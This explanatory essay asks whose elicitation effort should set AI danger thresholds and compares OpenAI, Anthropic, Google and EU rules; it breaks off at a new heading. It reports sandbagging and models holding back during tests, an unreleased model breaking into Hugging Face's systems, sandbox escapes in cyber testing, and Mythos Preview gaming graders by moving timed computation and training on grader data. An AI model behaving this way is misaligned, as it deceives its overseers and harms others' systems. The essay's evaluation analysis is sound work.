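# Whose elicitation effort should define the danger threshold for research-capable AI

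## The usable band and what elicitation does to it

AI developers decide whether a model is too dangerous to use by comparing what it can do with a threshold they set in advance. A trained model's performance depends on how people instruct it, which tools they connect to it, how much computing power they let it use and whether they train it further. Adjusting these factors to draw out a model's abilities is called elicitation. Two parties who do different amounts of it can reach different verdicts on the same model.

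The difficulty matters most for research-capable AI, meaning a model that can do substantial parts of AI research with little human help. Such a model could speed up alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems behave as people intend, but it could also speed up the building of stronger models. The skills that make it a good researcher may also make it a good hacker. Plans to use it for alignment research therefore depend on a usable band, a range of model strength in which AI is useful for that research but not yet catastrophically dangerous. At the band's lower edge a model becomes useful enough, and at its upper edge it becomes too dangerous.

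### The argument for using the interval

In *AI for AI safety* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a closely related interval, which he calls a "sweet spot". His argument starts from two feedback loops. In the first, capable AI systems help build more capable ones. In the second, safe access to capable systems improves society's ability to handle them, including alignment research, risk forecasting and the capacity to hold back development when safety requires it. If AI labour drives the first loop while safety work still depends on human researchers, Carlsmith expects disaster, at least if alignment is hard and developers show little restraint.

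He sets two conditions for the sweet spot. AI systems must be able to improve those safety capacities radically, "if relevant actors can succeed at eliciting these capabilities". They must also have no way of disempowering humanity that has a non-trivial chance of success, given the countermeasures in place. Better countermeasures therefore widen the sweet spot, and AI labour can help build them. The usable band differs slightly in that it concerns only alignment research, and its upper edge also accounts for catastrophes that people cause by stealing or misusing a model.

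Carlsmith sees the interval mainly as a good time to slow down. If developers can pause only for a limited time, pausing within the interval is more useful than pausing earlier, because AI systems can then contribute to safety work. A later pause would mean working with systems already able to take over. He concedes that this argument isn't conclusive. Early restraint might build the institutions that later restraint needs, and others have good reason to doubt a developer who races toward the danger point while promising to slow down at the last moment.

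The plan has had support inside the companies. OpenAI's former superalignment team aimed to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher and then scale up its work with large amounts of computing power. Carlsmith also associates a similar strategy with the AI safety researchers Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt, though he is unsure they would accept his framing. Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI risk, discussed the plan's assumptions in October 2025 on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. A practical worry in the episode's notes is that companies call redirecting AI labour to safety their strategy, but none has committed to redirecting a specific amount.

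Critics doubt that the band exists, or that anyone could use it. Connor Leahy and colleagues, whom Carlsmith quotes, argue that the plan gets the order wrong, because people need alignment before they can safely use AI for anything so important. The leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a long-standing AI safety organisation, held as of early 2024 that humanity should first enhance human intelligence and leave technical alignment to the enhanced people. Carlsmith himself allows that AI might become able to disempower humanity before it can help much. Even if the band exists, he says, developers could pass through it too fast for it to matter, or have time in it and still fail to get good safety work out of the models.

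That last possibility involves elicitation, which Carlsmith includes in his condition for usefulness but not in his condition for danger. He makes usefulness depend on whether people succeed in eliciting it, and adds in a note that they must be willing to use large amounts of computing power. Yet harmful abilities also need to be elicited, whether by a thief, a customer or the model itself as it works. A commenter on the essay raised the related objection that referring to a single danger line leaves open whose line it is, since different developers have different ones.

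### Means of elicitation

Four means do most of the work.

- Prompting changes only the text that the model receives. A tester may, for example, ask it to write out its reasoning before it answers, a technique known as chain-of-thought prompting.
- A scaffold is software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a way to work in many steps. With a code-running tool and a file of notes, a model that could only describe an experiment can run it and correct its own mistakes.
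- Inference compute is computing power spent on running a model, as opposed to training it. In best-of-N sampling, for instance, a user generates many answers and keeps the best.
- Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a chosen task or kind of data. A few thousand solved debugging problems may turn a passable debugger into a good one, and other data can train away a model's refusals.

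Prompting, scaffolds and extra inference compute do not change the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Fine-tuning does change them, but it starts from the same weights and costs far less than training a new model. Anyone who has the weights can fine-tune the model without the developer.

Repeated attempts can move a model from below a danger threshold to above it without any change to its weights. Suppose a developer calls a model dangerous once it solves a certain hard task at least half the time, and the model succeeds in 5% of single attempts. With one attempt per task, it is far below the threshold. A second tester makes N attempts and keeps any that works. If the attempts are independent and the tester can recognise a success, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^N, where p is the chance of success on a single attempt. With p = 0.05 and N = 50, this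 is about 92%, which is above the threshold.

Real gains are usually smaller, because repeated attempts by one model share the same blind spots. They also depend on how easily the results can be checked. A computer can often check within seconds whether an attack on software has worked, while experts may need weeks to judge a proposed alignment method. Extra attempts could therefore raise a model's dangerous abilities faster than its useful ones. Carlsmith lists the difficulty of evaluating AI safety work among his core objections to the plan. Another is that a power-seeking model might deliberately do worse at safety research than at other tasks, which would hide some of its ability from its users.

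Even careful developers leave out some of these methods. Anthropic (2026), in an October 2024 entry in its running log of updates, reviewed the first year of its safety policy and found that some of its evaluations had lacked chain-of-thought prompting or best-of-N sampling. The company thought the risk of a substantial underestimate was low and began to track such gaps. Scaffolds also keep improving after a model's release, so OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rulebook for severe risks, treats any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do.

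### How a threshold works in a company framework

A capability threshold describes something a model could do, or help someone do, that would call for stronger protection. To set one, OpenAI identifies a specific way a model could lead to catastrophe and writes down the ability that would make that possible. Before deployment, it runs automated tests on each covered model, having decided in advance what score would suggest that the model has reached the threshold. An internal Safety Advisory Group weighs the results with other evidence. The group can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for deeper study. OpenAI's leadership then accepts or rejects the group's recommendations.

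OpenAI uses two levels, High and Critical. A High model needs adequate safeguards before deployment and suitable security during development. A Critical model needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that its model Astra might have reached the Critical level for cyberattack. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company required monitoring whenever anyone ran Astra with tools and applied the strictest security to all work on the model. It also paused some training for two weeks and put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, partly because of Astra and partly because another of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face.

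Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, ties thresholds to action more loosely. For each threshold, it gives Anthropic's own plans and a more ambitious recommendation for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow alone. A model that crosses the threshold for AI research counts as "highly capable", and Anthropic must then submit its risk report to outside review if it has removed important information from the public version. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it commits to delaying development and deployment as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk.

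### The thresholds for automated AI research

Anthropic's threshold covers AI systems that can fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security. For now the company evaluates only AI research and development. It will consider the threshold met in either of two cases:

- Its models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five.
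- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities as a whole to advance at double the previous rate. The comparison is both with the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions to the research and with the fastest rate it has seen without them over at least three model generations. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so that a continued trend would probably bring still greater acceleration.

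Doubling here means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold "effective scaleup". A year at double the rate would therefore bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' productivity is a weaker condition, because twice the input need not yield twice the progress. The wording of version 3.0 allowed either reading, and Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it meant doubled progress.

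OpenAI calls the corresponding category AI self-improvement. A model is High if its impact is "equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with those researchers' position in 2024. High models require security controls that meet the High standard. A model is Critical if it is capable of recursive self-improvement, which OpenAI equates with fully automated AI research and development. Either of two indicators is enough. The leading indicator is a superhuman research-scientist agent. The lagging indicator is a generation of model improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to its o3, in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024 (for example, four weeks), sustained for several months. OpenAI has committed to halting further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard.

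The number five in these definitions refers to cost at Anthropic and to calendar time at OpenAI. On speed alone, Anthropic's test looks easier to meet because it requires a doubling and OpenAI's requires a fivefold acceleration, but the two companies measure from different baselines. Such thresholds are also hard to apply. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of its AI research threshold, but admitted that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and relied on more subjective judgement than it would like.

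OpenAI's wording may change. On 18 August 2026 the company announced that it would revise the Preparedness Framework, and Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* that the work was already under way. OpenAI does not appear to have published a replacement by early December. In late September, it wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still working on a framework to codify its newer practices, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, still sorts evaluations by the High and Critical levels. A separate document from May, the Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, 2026), explains how the company meets new legal requirements and leaves the Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

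### Dangers that come with research ability

Automated research is dangerous in its own right because of its speed. If a company's models improve several times faster than before, its oversight methods may no longer keep up, even if no one uses the models to attack anything. Anthropic adds that acceleration in AI could make every other threat on its list develop very quickly. Cyberattack and help with biological weapons are different abilities that can cause harm in their own ways. OpenAI sets separate thresholds for each, while Anthropic's policy has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons but none for cyberattack. Anthropic also has a category for AI systems that could sabotage the work entrusted to them, for instance by manipulating how a company trains their successors.

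These abilities tend to grow together, since writing research code and finding flaws in software draw on many of the same skills. But they need not reach their danger levels together, a danger level being the elicited capability at which a given route to harm becomes unacceptable. OpenAI rates both GPT-6.2 models, Astra and Sol, Critical for cyberattack, as EconoTimes reported in *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), but only Astra reaches the less severe High threshold for self-improvement. Sol may still be useful to alignment researchers, because High was never meant to mark the lower edge of the band. For a model with Sol's ratings, cyberattack would set the upper edge, rather than the automation of research.

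### Whose effort counts

Each of these thresholds depends on elicitation, but the wording seldom specifies how much to assume, and a threshold is incomplete until it states whose effort it assumes. Anthropic's limit on cost comes close to an elicitation budget. If its models could replace the research staff only at ten times the price, they would not meet the substitution test. That is reasonable for a company asking whether its models could soon run its own laboratory, but a government that had stolen the weights might be willing to pay ten times the price. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains the Critical rating by what the model can do "with the right tools and access". Those words would mean different things for an evaluator with a week to spare, a criminal group with a fine-tuned copy and an agent that writes its own tools.

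## What a reference actor is, and which ones current rules name

A reference actor is the person, group or system whose elicitation effort a developer or regulator assumes when comparing a model with a danger threshold. The actor may be real, like a company's own testing team, or imagined, like a terrorist cell with one chemistry graduate. Choosing one makes the comparison specific. Testers can at least try to find out whether four graduates with $50,000 and a month could get a model to help them build a weapon, but it is hard to test whether a model "can help to build a weapon" without specifying who is using it.

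### Five properties of an actor

How much an actor can draw out of a model depends on five properties.

- Access covers what the actor can do to the model. An ordinary customer can only send requests through the developer's interface, where filters and monitoring apply. A customer with fine-tuning access can also retrain a copy on the developer's servers, and anyone who holds the weights needs no servers but their own. A company's testers often have a helpful-only model, a version that follows instructions without refusing harmful ones.
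- Skill includes knowledge of AI methods and of the harmful field itself. A good machine-learning engineer may be unable to tell which of a model's answers about a pathogen are wrong.
- Money and compute pay for longer runs, repeated attempts, training data and hired experts.
- Time matters because elicitation involves trial and error. Evaluators may have three weeks before a release, while a thief can go on working with stolen weights for years.
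- The available techniques depend on the date. Nobody who tests a model in March can use a scaffold that its inventors publish in June.

Changing just one of these can reverse the verdict on a model. Suppose two criminal groups want a model's help in breaking into company networks. Each has four experienced programmers, $50,000, a month to work and the same published techniques. One group uses the model as ordinary customers, so it runs into refusals and loses its accounts when the developer notices it. The other has a stolen copy of the weights, so it can train the refusals away and work unobserved. On a set of practice networks, the customers get the model to break into 10% and the thieves get it to break into 60%. If the danger threshold is 50%, the model is acceptable with the customers as the reference actor but too dangerous with the thieves.

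Let C(M, A) be the capability that actor A can elicit from model M on a set of tasks, and let D be the danger level for one route to harm. The model is too dangerous by actor A's standard when C(M, A) ≥ D. The elicitation gap between actors A and B is C(M, A) − C(M, B), which is 50 percentage points in the example.

An actor with at least as much of all five properties as another should do at least as well, since it could copy what the other does. In most real comparisons, though, neither actor is ahead on all five. A company's evaluators may have a helpful-only model and excellent internal tools but only a few weeks, while a foreign intelligence service may have years and hundreds of specialists but only a customer's access. There is no general way to tell which of them would get more out of the model.

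### Bounding people and bounding the model

*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, defines a capability evaluation as a procedure that produces an upper bound on a model's score on some measure of risk in a particular deployment. The developer usually picks the measure, builds test tasks that resemble the dangerous activity, elicits the model's best performance on them and extrapolates from the results to real use.

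In one of the essay's examples, researchers measure how many backdoors, or hidden security flaws, a model inserts into a company's code. They build programming problems in which the model tries to insert backdoors despite monitoring. A red team, which plays the attacker, then prompts the model to carry out the most promising attacks, and the researchers use statistics and game theory to estimate an upper bound on the number of backdoors in a real deployment. If the red team does poor work, the real number could exceed that estimate, and even careful statistics afterward cannot correct the error.

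Redwood Research separates two purposes that elicitation can serve in such a test. Human-bounding elicitation puts an upper limit on what a human adversary could achieve by modifying the model or interacting with it, such as by fine-tuning it or building a scaffold. Generalization-bounding elicitation puts an upper limit on what the model might do without an attacker, if something it encounters in deployment "unlocks" dangerous behaviour. For instance, a model might hold back during testing and then perform at full strength once it is working inside the company.

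Human-bounding and generalization-bounding elicitation are easy to confuse because both use prompting, scaffolds and fine-tuning, but they have different reference actors. The actor in human-bounding elicitation is a person or group using the model as a tool, while in generalization-bounding elicitation it is the deployed model itself. The five properties then describe the model's own situation: which systems it can reach, what information it has, how much compute it can use, how long it runs and which methods it can find or invent.

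A thorough evaluation may need two steps. The developer first has a red team stand in for a user who tries to adapt the model to a dangerous task. The developer then builds a version of the model that pessimistically represents how the original might behave in deployment.

For human-bounding elicitation under fixed conditions, the check is fairly simple in principle, because the developer compares its red team's labour and skills with those of the likely attackers. Generalization-bounding elicitation is harder to check, since a skilled and well-funded team may still fail to bring out something that the model does not show. Redwood Research lists three reasons why even a helpful-only model might underperform:

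- It might be sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test in order to appear safer.
- It might have kept some aversion to harmful tasks.
- It might imitate the way a human would attempt a task when another strategy would suit it better.

A developer can hope that helpful-only training removes a general aversion to harm, because the aversion should show up on many tasks, including any harmful ones in the training data. Sandbagging could be much more selective. If a model holds back only on the few tests that matter most, training it on other tasks may not change that behaviour.

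The obvious remedy is to fine-tune the model on the dangerous ability itself, but suitable tasks are scarce. Suppose a developer has ten and randomly assigns five to training and five to testing. The model then does badly on a test task that involves collusion (secret cooperation between AI systems). The developer can't conclude that the model is unable to collude, because the training set contained nothing like that task and the model may still be sandbagging on it.

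Learning from human demonstrations has limits too. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents called the scoring function about eight times as often as the human experts, so training an agent to copy the experts might make it worse. According to the essay, the models of the time were probably incapable of targeted sandbagging, so prompting a helpful-only model was enough. That judgement concerned much weaker models than today's, and a developer would have to make it again for each new model.

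### Substitutes, and why they go out of date

A developer can't hire the actual terrorists or thieves to test its model, and it can't observe a deployment that has not happened yet. Redwood Research describes the way round this as a substitution. The developer replaces the untrusted person or model with a "bounding adversary", a stand-in at least as dangerous as whatever it replaces. In the notation above, a substitute S bounds an actor A when C(M, S) ≥ C(M, A). If the substitute cannot bring the model up to the danger level, A cannot do so either:

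C(M, A) ≤ C(M, S) < D

The reasoning doesn't work in reverse, because A might fall short of the danger level even if the substitute reaches it. Using a very strong substitute therefore makes approvals safer but also rules out some models that the real attackers could not have misused.

The essay's example of a good substitute is a red team of 100 full-time contractors standing in for lone-wolf terrorists. The team probably outnumbers all such terrorists, and each member is probably more skilled. One can dispute the numbers, but the comparison is specific enough to make the disagreement clear.

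The comparison becomes much harder when the techniques keep improving. Suppose a developer publishes a model's weights after a careful test, and a year later other researchers have found better ways to fine-tune the model and better scaffolds to run it in. An attacker can now get more from the same weights than the red team could, so the old result is no longer an upper bound on what an attacker can do. Redwood Research concludes that a developer "probably cannot" produce a red team whose results would bound what the entire machine-learning research community could do.

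The size of that community is a problem even without new theory. If 1,000 groups work independently, and each has a 0.5% chance of finding a method that lifts a model over the danger level, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.995^1000, or about 99%. Once the successful group publishes its method, the other 999 can use it too. A red team far better than any single group could easily miss a method that the 1,000 groups together would find.

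Redwood Research offers two remedies. A developer can forecast how much elicitation will improve and leave room for it, or it can test repeatedly, treating a changing deployment as a series of short periods in which conditions stay fixed. The red team can stay ahead of lone-wolf terrorists by reading the same published papers they do, without having to out-invent the research community. This argument is weaker against a state, which may develop its own methods and keep them secret.

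Repeated testing also depends on the developer still being able to act on the results. If the model runs only on the developer's own secure servers, the developer can restrict or withdraw it when a new test shows that it is dangerous. After the model's weights are stolen or openly released, a new test can still reveal a danger, but the developer can no longer withdraw the model. The original forecast then has to cover everything that anyone might learn to do with the weights for as long as they are useful.

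### OpenAI and Google

In its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, which it is now rewriting, OpenAI says that its evaluations should come close to everything that "the adversary contemplated by our threat model" could get out of a model. It gives evaluators three practical instructions:

- Use the most capable system settings.
- Use a version of the model that almost never refuses the test tasks on safety grounds.
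- Use the best scaffolds available at the time.

Testers should aim to approximate the high end of the elicitation that OpenAI expects from people trying to misuse the model. They should also adjust their methods to the access those people will have, for example by fine-tuning the model if OpenAI plans to release its weights.

This is fairly precise about access and techniques, but the actor's skill, money and time depend on the threat model, which varies. The High threshold for biological and chemical weapons concerns help for a "novice", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, while one route to the Critical threshold involves an expert. The Critical threshold for cyberattack does not require a human adversary, because a model with tools can meet it by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human intervention. The thresholds for AI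 self-improvement have no adversary either, and they use OpenAI's own research as the point of comparison.

Someone who stole a model's weights would have the same access as someone who downloaded a released model, but OpenAI's example mentions only planned releases. OpenAI deals with theft mainly through security controls, so whether a thief with a fine-tuned copy counts as "the adversary" may depend on how confident the company is in its security.

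OpenAI also allows for the possibility that the actor is the model itself. It treats sandbagging as a research topic and proposes either finding an elicitation method that overcomes it or setting a conservative upper bound on what the model would have scored if it had not sandbagged.

OpenAI treats any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on a model's capabilities, so it promises to watch for new methods and reassess its evaluations as needed. It may also reassess a model when access conditions change, for instance when customers can newly fine-tune it. OpenAI's compliance document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, repeats the lower-bound rule and adds "appropriate safety margins". OpenAI explains there that it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out.

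The lower-bound rule is honest, but Redwood Research wants an evaluation to give an upper bound. A lower bound can show that a model is dangerous but cannot by itself show that it is safe, so all of the reassurance has to come from the margin. OpenAI gives no figure for that margin.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, focuses on the systems that people are likely to build from a model in each risk scenario. Google seeks to cover these systems in its tests by applying "appropriate scaffolding, inference compute, and other augmentations". Fine-tuning might count as an augmentation, though Google does not mention it in that passage. Some of the thresholds describe an attacker more fully. For example, the one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons concerns help to "low to medium resourced actors".

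The word "appropriate" leaves much to the evaluators' judgment. Google DeepMind acknowledged in 2025 that the right amount of elicitation effort remained an open question. Google sets alert thresholds meant to warn it if a model might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. If progress seems too fast for the remaining buffer before that level, Google may test more often or adjust the alerts.

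In a separate note on machine-learning research, Google accepts that other actors may put "significantly more effort" into eliciting capabilities than it puts into assessing risk, and concludes that its evaluations must be conservative. It makes an exception for AI research because it does not expect any other group to work significantly harder at that than it does. It may therefore use its own progress in speeding up AI research as evidence, alongside formal tests. In effect, Google treats itself as the reference actor for automated research and assumes more determined outsiders for other dangers.

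### Anthropic before and after 2026

Anthropic's older policy gives the fullest description of an outside attacker. Version 2.2, which took effect in May 2025, required Anthropic to show that researchers could not elicit sufficiently useful results "when given enough resources to extrapolate to realistic attackers". Testers had to assume that attackers might steal the weights or find jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's refusals, so they had to test models without the safety training that could hide dangerous abilities. They also had to consider scaffolding, fine-tuning and expert prompting. At a minimum, they had to do basic fine-tuning for following instructions, using tools and reducing refusals.

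Version 2.2 also required that a model be unlikely to reach a threshold unless there were surprising advances in "widely accessible" methods. Anthropic defined these as methods available to a moderately resourced group without large amounts of custom infrastructure or confidential information. The policy left some margin in case someone stole the model in the months after testing, or modified it through Anthropic's own fine-tuning products. Testers had to forecast further gains informally, and six months' worth of new elicitation methods triggered another full assessment. Anthropic admitted that estimating these future effects was very difficult.

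The standard had replaced a numerical one. According to Anthropic's change log, the original 2023 policy included specifics such as using 1% of compute for elicitation and keeping a sixfold buffer. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced these with a general requirement to match the expected efforts of potential adversaries, on the grounds that specific methods can become outdated. The new requirement is harder to verify, because reasonable people may disagree about what a realistic attacker would do, whereas anyone with the records can check whether a company spent 1% of its compute.

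The February 2026 rewrite of the policy removed that language. Version 3.4, in force since July, does not require testing models with the effort of realistic attackers, and the phrase about matching adversaries appears only in the change log's entry for 2024. Anthropic now promises to put "significant effort" into investigating the case for risk, for example through capability evaluations, and to publish the evidence in regular risk reports.

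The policy still refers to attackers, but now does so in its thresholds and in the safety arguments that Anthropic recommends to the whole industry. For a well-resourced team, the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons gives the example of a programme with millions of dollars and support from people with recent doctorates from top international programmes. The elicitation clause in version 2.2 was not this specific about money and skill. For automated research, Anthropic recommends that developers address users backed by leading states and malicious employees with the highest level of access. The argument about employees should account for the fact that internal tools have fewer restrictions and that an insider might modify the model.

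Another part of version 3.4 comes close to Redwood Research's idea of a substitute. For models at the automated-research threshold, Anthropic plans to develop its internal red team until it finds potential jailbreaks better than all the participants in its bug bounty programmes combined. These programmes pay outsiders to report flaws, so the company would be measuring its own staff against a real crowd of outsiders. However, the comparison covers only jailbreaks, which someone who had stolen the model's weights would not need.

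Under version 2.2, Anthropic promised that its testers would match a realistic attacker, so readers of its results could ask whether they had. Under version 3.4, Anthropic can meet the policy's wording with a risk report that doesn't address that question. This change does not show that Anthropic tests less thoroughly. Its evaluators may well work as before, and it also has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for legal requirements.

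### The EU Code of Practice

The European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act, and OpenAI presents its Frontier Governance Framework as its public summary under the Code. Under Appendix 3 of the safety and security chapter, signatories must use state-of-the-art elicitation that minimises the risks of eliciting too little of a model's capabilities and of the model deceiving its testers, for instance by sandbagging. Listed methods include changing the amount of inference compute, adding scaffolds and tools, fine-tuning and prompt engineering.

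The clause also requires signatories to at least match the elicitation abilities of the misuse actors relevant to the risk scenario and the expected conditions of use, such as comparable scaffolds and tools. It therefore covers human attackers and, because it addresses deception and realistic conditions, part of the purpose of generalization-bounding elicitation. It does not set a budget or a number of weeks. Companies write their own risk scenarios, so they also have considerable influence over which misuse actors are relevant.

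The five texts compare as follows.

| Rule | Whose effort testers should match | Access | Skill, money and time | Later techniques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 | The adversary in the threat model | Almost no refusals; fine-tuning if OpenAI will release the weights | Vary with the threat model | Any one-time test is a lower bound |
| Google, version 3.1 | Likely builders of systems in each risk scenario; Google itself for AI research | Scaffolds and "other augmentations" | "Appropriate" to the scenario | Alert thresholds and possible extra tests |
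| Anthropic, version 2.2 | Realistic attackers | Stolen weights and fine-tuning | A moderately resourced group | Forecasts; full retest after six months of new methods |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | None specified for tests | None specified for tests | Specific only in a weapons threshold | Risk reports every three to six months |
| EU Code, Appendix 3 | Relevant misuse actors, under expected conditions of use | Fine-tuning among the listed methods | Those of the relevant actors | State-of-the-art methods |

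None of these rules gives a budget or a number of working days for elicitation, so two companies could follow the same wording and still do very different amounts of work.

### How graders scored the frameworks

In December 2025, SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, published a study of twelve companies' safety frameworks. The study, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), graded them on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether a company justifies that its elicitation methods are "comprehensive enough to match the elicitation efforts of potential threat actors".

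The scale runs from 0%, for no mention, to 100%, for an exemplary treatment. A score of 25% means the framework partly addresses the criterion with few details, 50% means it does so moderately with important gaps, 75% means only minor gaps remain, and 90% means the treatment is excellent. Firm commitments score higher than phrases like "we may consider". One researcher gave the initial scores for this part of the study, and two others reviewed them for consistency.

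OpenAI scored highest on the elicitation criterion, with 90%, for describing several strategies in some detail. Anthropic and Microsoft each received 75%, as both acknowledged the need to match realistic attackers and listed some methods but gave no quantities. Google DeepMind, Meta and the Emirati company G42 scored 50%, and Amazon 25%. The other five (xAI, NVIDIA, Magic, Naver and Cohere) scored zero. SaferAI discloses that it helped G42 write its framework.

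These scores already need some updating. Stelling and colleagues graded version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, the one with the clause on realistic attackers. Version 3.4 would presumably score much lower on the same criterion. Google also published version 3.1 of its framework after the grading.

A high score also doesn't show that a company carries out elicitation well, because the researchers read only the published frameworks and checked whether each company describes a process. OpenAI could earn 90% without committing to any particular amount of work. The study's overall scores reveal little about elicitation, since this criterion makes up only 1.5% of a company's total (25% × 50% × 40% × 30%, the weights at each level of the grading scheme). Anthropic leads overall with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI at 33%, while Microsoft gets 18% despite its good result on elicitation.

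The companies did worse on criteria about change over time. Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest, at 50%, for explaining how they take later improvements, such as fine-tuning and scaffolds, into account. Microsoft had committed to retesting its models at least every six months to account for such improvements. Stelling and colleagues also looked for any commitment to track risks outside the company, such as more capable attackers or the falling cost of elicitation. Ten of the twelve companies scored 10% or less. Google DeepMind received 50%, partly for using its own progress in AI research as evidence. Meta received 25% for acknowledging that money may become less of a barrier to misuse.

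## The developer's own evaluators as the standard

Company rules leave the amount of elicitation open, so the effort behind a verdict is usually whatever the developer's own evaluators manage before a decision is due. A developer could defend this as a deliberate choice of reference actor. The argument has three premises:

1. Evaluators have the best access to the model. They can test a helpful-only version, fine-tune it and draw on all the compute the company is willing to spend.
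2. Evaluators can document and repeat their work, so outsiders can judge how hard they tried and later models can face the same test.
3. Nobody else who reaches the model will get more out of it.

Under the last premise, the developer's evaluators are a substitute, in Redwood Research's sense, for every actor who can use the model. A result below the danger level would therefore hold for everyone. The main reason to believe this is that the evaluators have good access to the model, and good records let outsiders check it. Using the evaluators' result as the standard is also convenient, because it may be the only result available before release.

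### Access, and the time to use it

Evaluators have better access than customers. When OpenAI measured how well its model Astra could attack software, it used the access level it planned for vetted security work rather than the default configuration. But access is only one of the five properties of an actor, and evaluators often have little time or use little compute.

A biology test shows how small the budget can be. In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes a task in which the model had to analyse a small set of measurements and design new RNA sequences. The model had two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and one million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Its average performance over eight attempts beat three quarters of the 57 human specialists who had done the same task, but not the best of them. Because the model was tested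 with only one budget, we can't tell whether its ability or its budget kept it below the best human.

The UK government's AI Security Institute handles this better in The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. It gives recent models up to 100 million tokens per attempt and plots steps completed against tokens used, so readers can see whether a model was still improving when it reached the token limit. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, doing so in 3 of its 10 attempts, and it averaged 22 steps per attempt. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, averaged 16.

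The number of attempts also matters. If Mythos Preview's true success rate is 30%, an evaluator who can make only one attempt will miss the ability 70% of the time, while one who makes ten will miss it about 3% of the time, even if both have the same access to the model.

Astra is the clearest recent case of a verdict that changed as testing went on. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra met the Critical level, based on evaluations from the previous few days and expert assessments. On 1 September, it announced that Astra met that level.

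In between, the testers had added harder tests. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark for turning known software flaws into working attacks. The benchmark couldn't measure anything higher, and OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the answers in training. So OpenAI built a new version from 20 serious flaws, disclosed between June and August, in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra did far better on it than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer tokens. It also found two unreported flaws and used them in an attack.

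Experts then set Astra to work on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, it found previously unknown flaws and combined them into an attack that escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the computer as soon as someone opened a web file. In the operating system, it went from an ordinary user account to full control.

Elicitation alone may not explain why the assessment changed. OpenAI had paused some of Astra's training and then continued smaller-scale work, and it didn't specify in either announcement that both assessments concerned the same version, so part of the change could come from the model. The case does support the rule that OpenAI applied. If OpenAI had waited for proof of Critical ability, Astra would have stayed at the lower level for another 25 days. Because it acted on "cannot rule out", the stricter controls were in place while testing continued.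 A rule like this makes up for some of the evaluators' shortage of time, though it will also hold back some models that further testing would have cleared.

### Repeatable tests and best efforts

Evaluators have the advantage of keeping good records, since attackers don't publish their methods and most customers don't record what they tried. But a test that evaluators can repeat exactly is rarely the one that gets the most from a model.

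In Anthropic's kernel task, for example, the model has to speed up a small piece of heavily used code. Anthropic treats a 200-fold speedup as equal to eight hours of skilled human work and 300-fold as equal to forty. With the standard scaffold (the software around the model), Opus 4.6 reached 190-fold, just under the eight-hour mark. With an experimental scaffold it reached 427-fold, far above the forty-hour mark. Its much stronger successor, Mythos Preview, reached 399-fold with the standard scaffold, less than Opus 4.6 achieved with the experimental one.

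Both of Opus 4.6's scores are correct, but they serve different purposes. Testers have to keep the scaffold the same to compare two models, but to learn how dangerous one model could be, they should use the best scaffold they have, even if it didn't exist when they tested the last model. A threshold set by evaluators needs the score from the best scaffold.

Documentation helped Anthropic catch mistakes. Its evaluators found a bug that had limited models to 200,000 tokens of text at a time, even those able to handle a million. They reran the tests on Opus 4.6 and found that the correction did not affect their earlier decisions. They also check the records of each run for cheating, which can make a model look better than it is. In one test, Mythos Preview moved the real computation out of the part of the program that the testers were timing. In another, it found the data that the grader would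 use and trained a forecasting model on them. Anthropic excluded such runs from the scores.

A more basic problem is that models outgrow the tests. Anthropic designed these research tasks to rule out danger. A model that failed them presumably lacked skills needed to speed up AI research, but a model that passed didn't necessarily have them. By April, recent models were crossing the thresholds on all but one task, and Anthropic acknowledged that the tasks no longer provided evidence that its models fell short. It kept reporting the scores for comparison but stopped using them for the decision.

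### The company as a better elicitor than its testers

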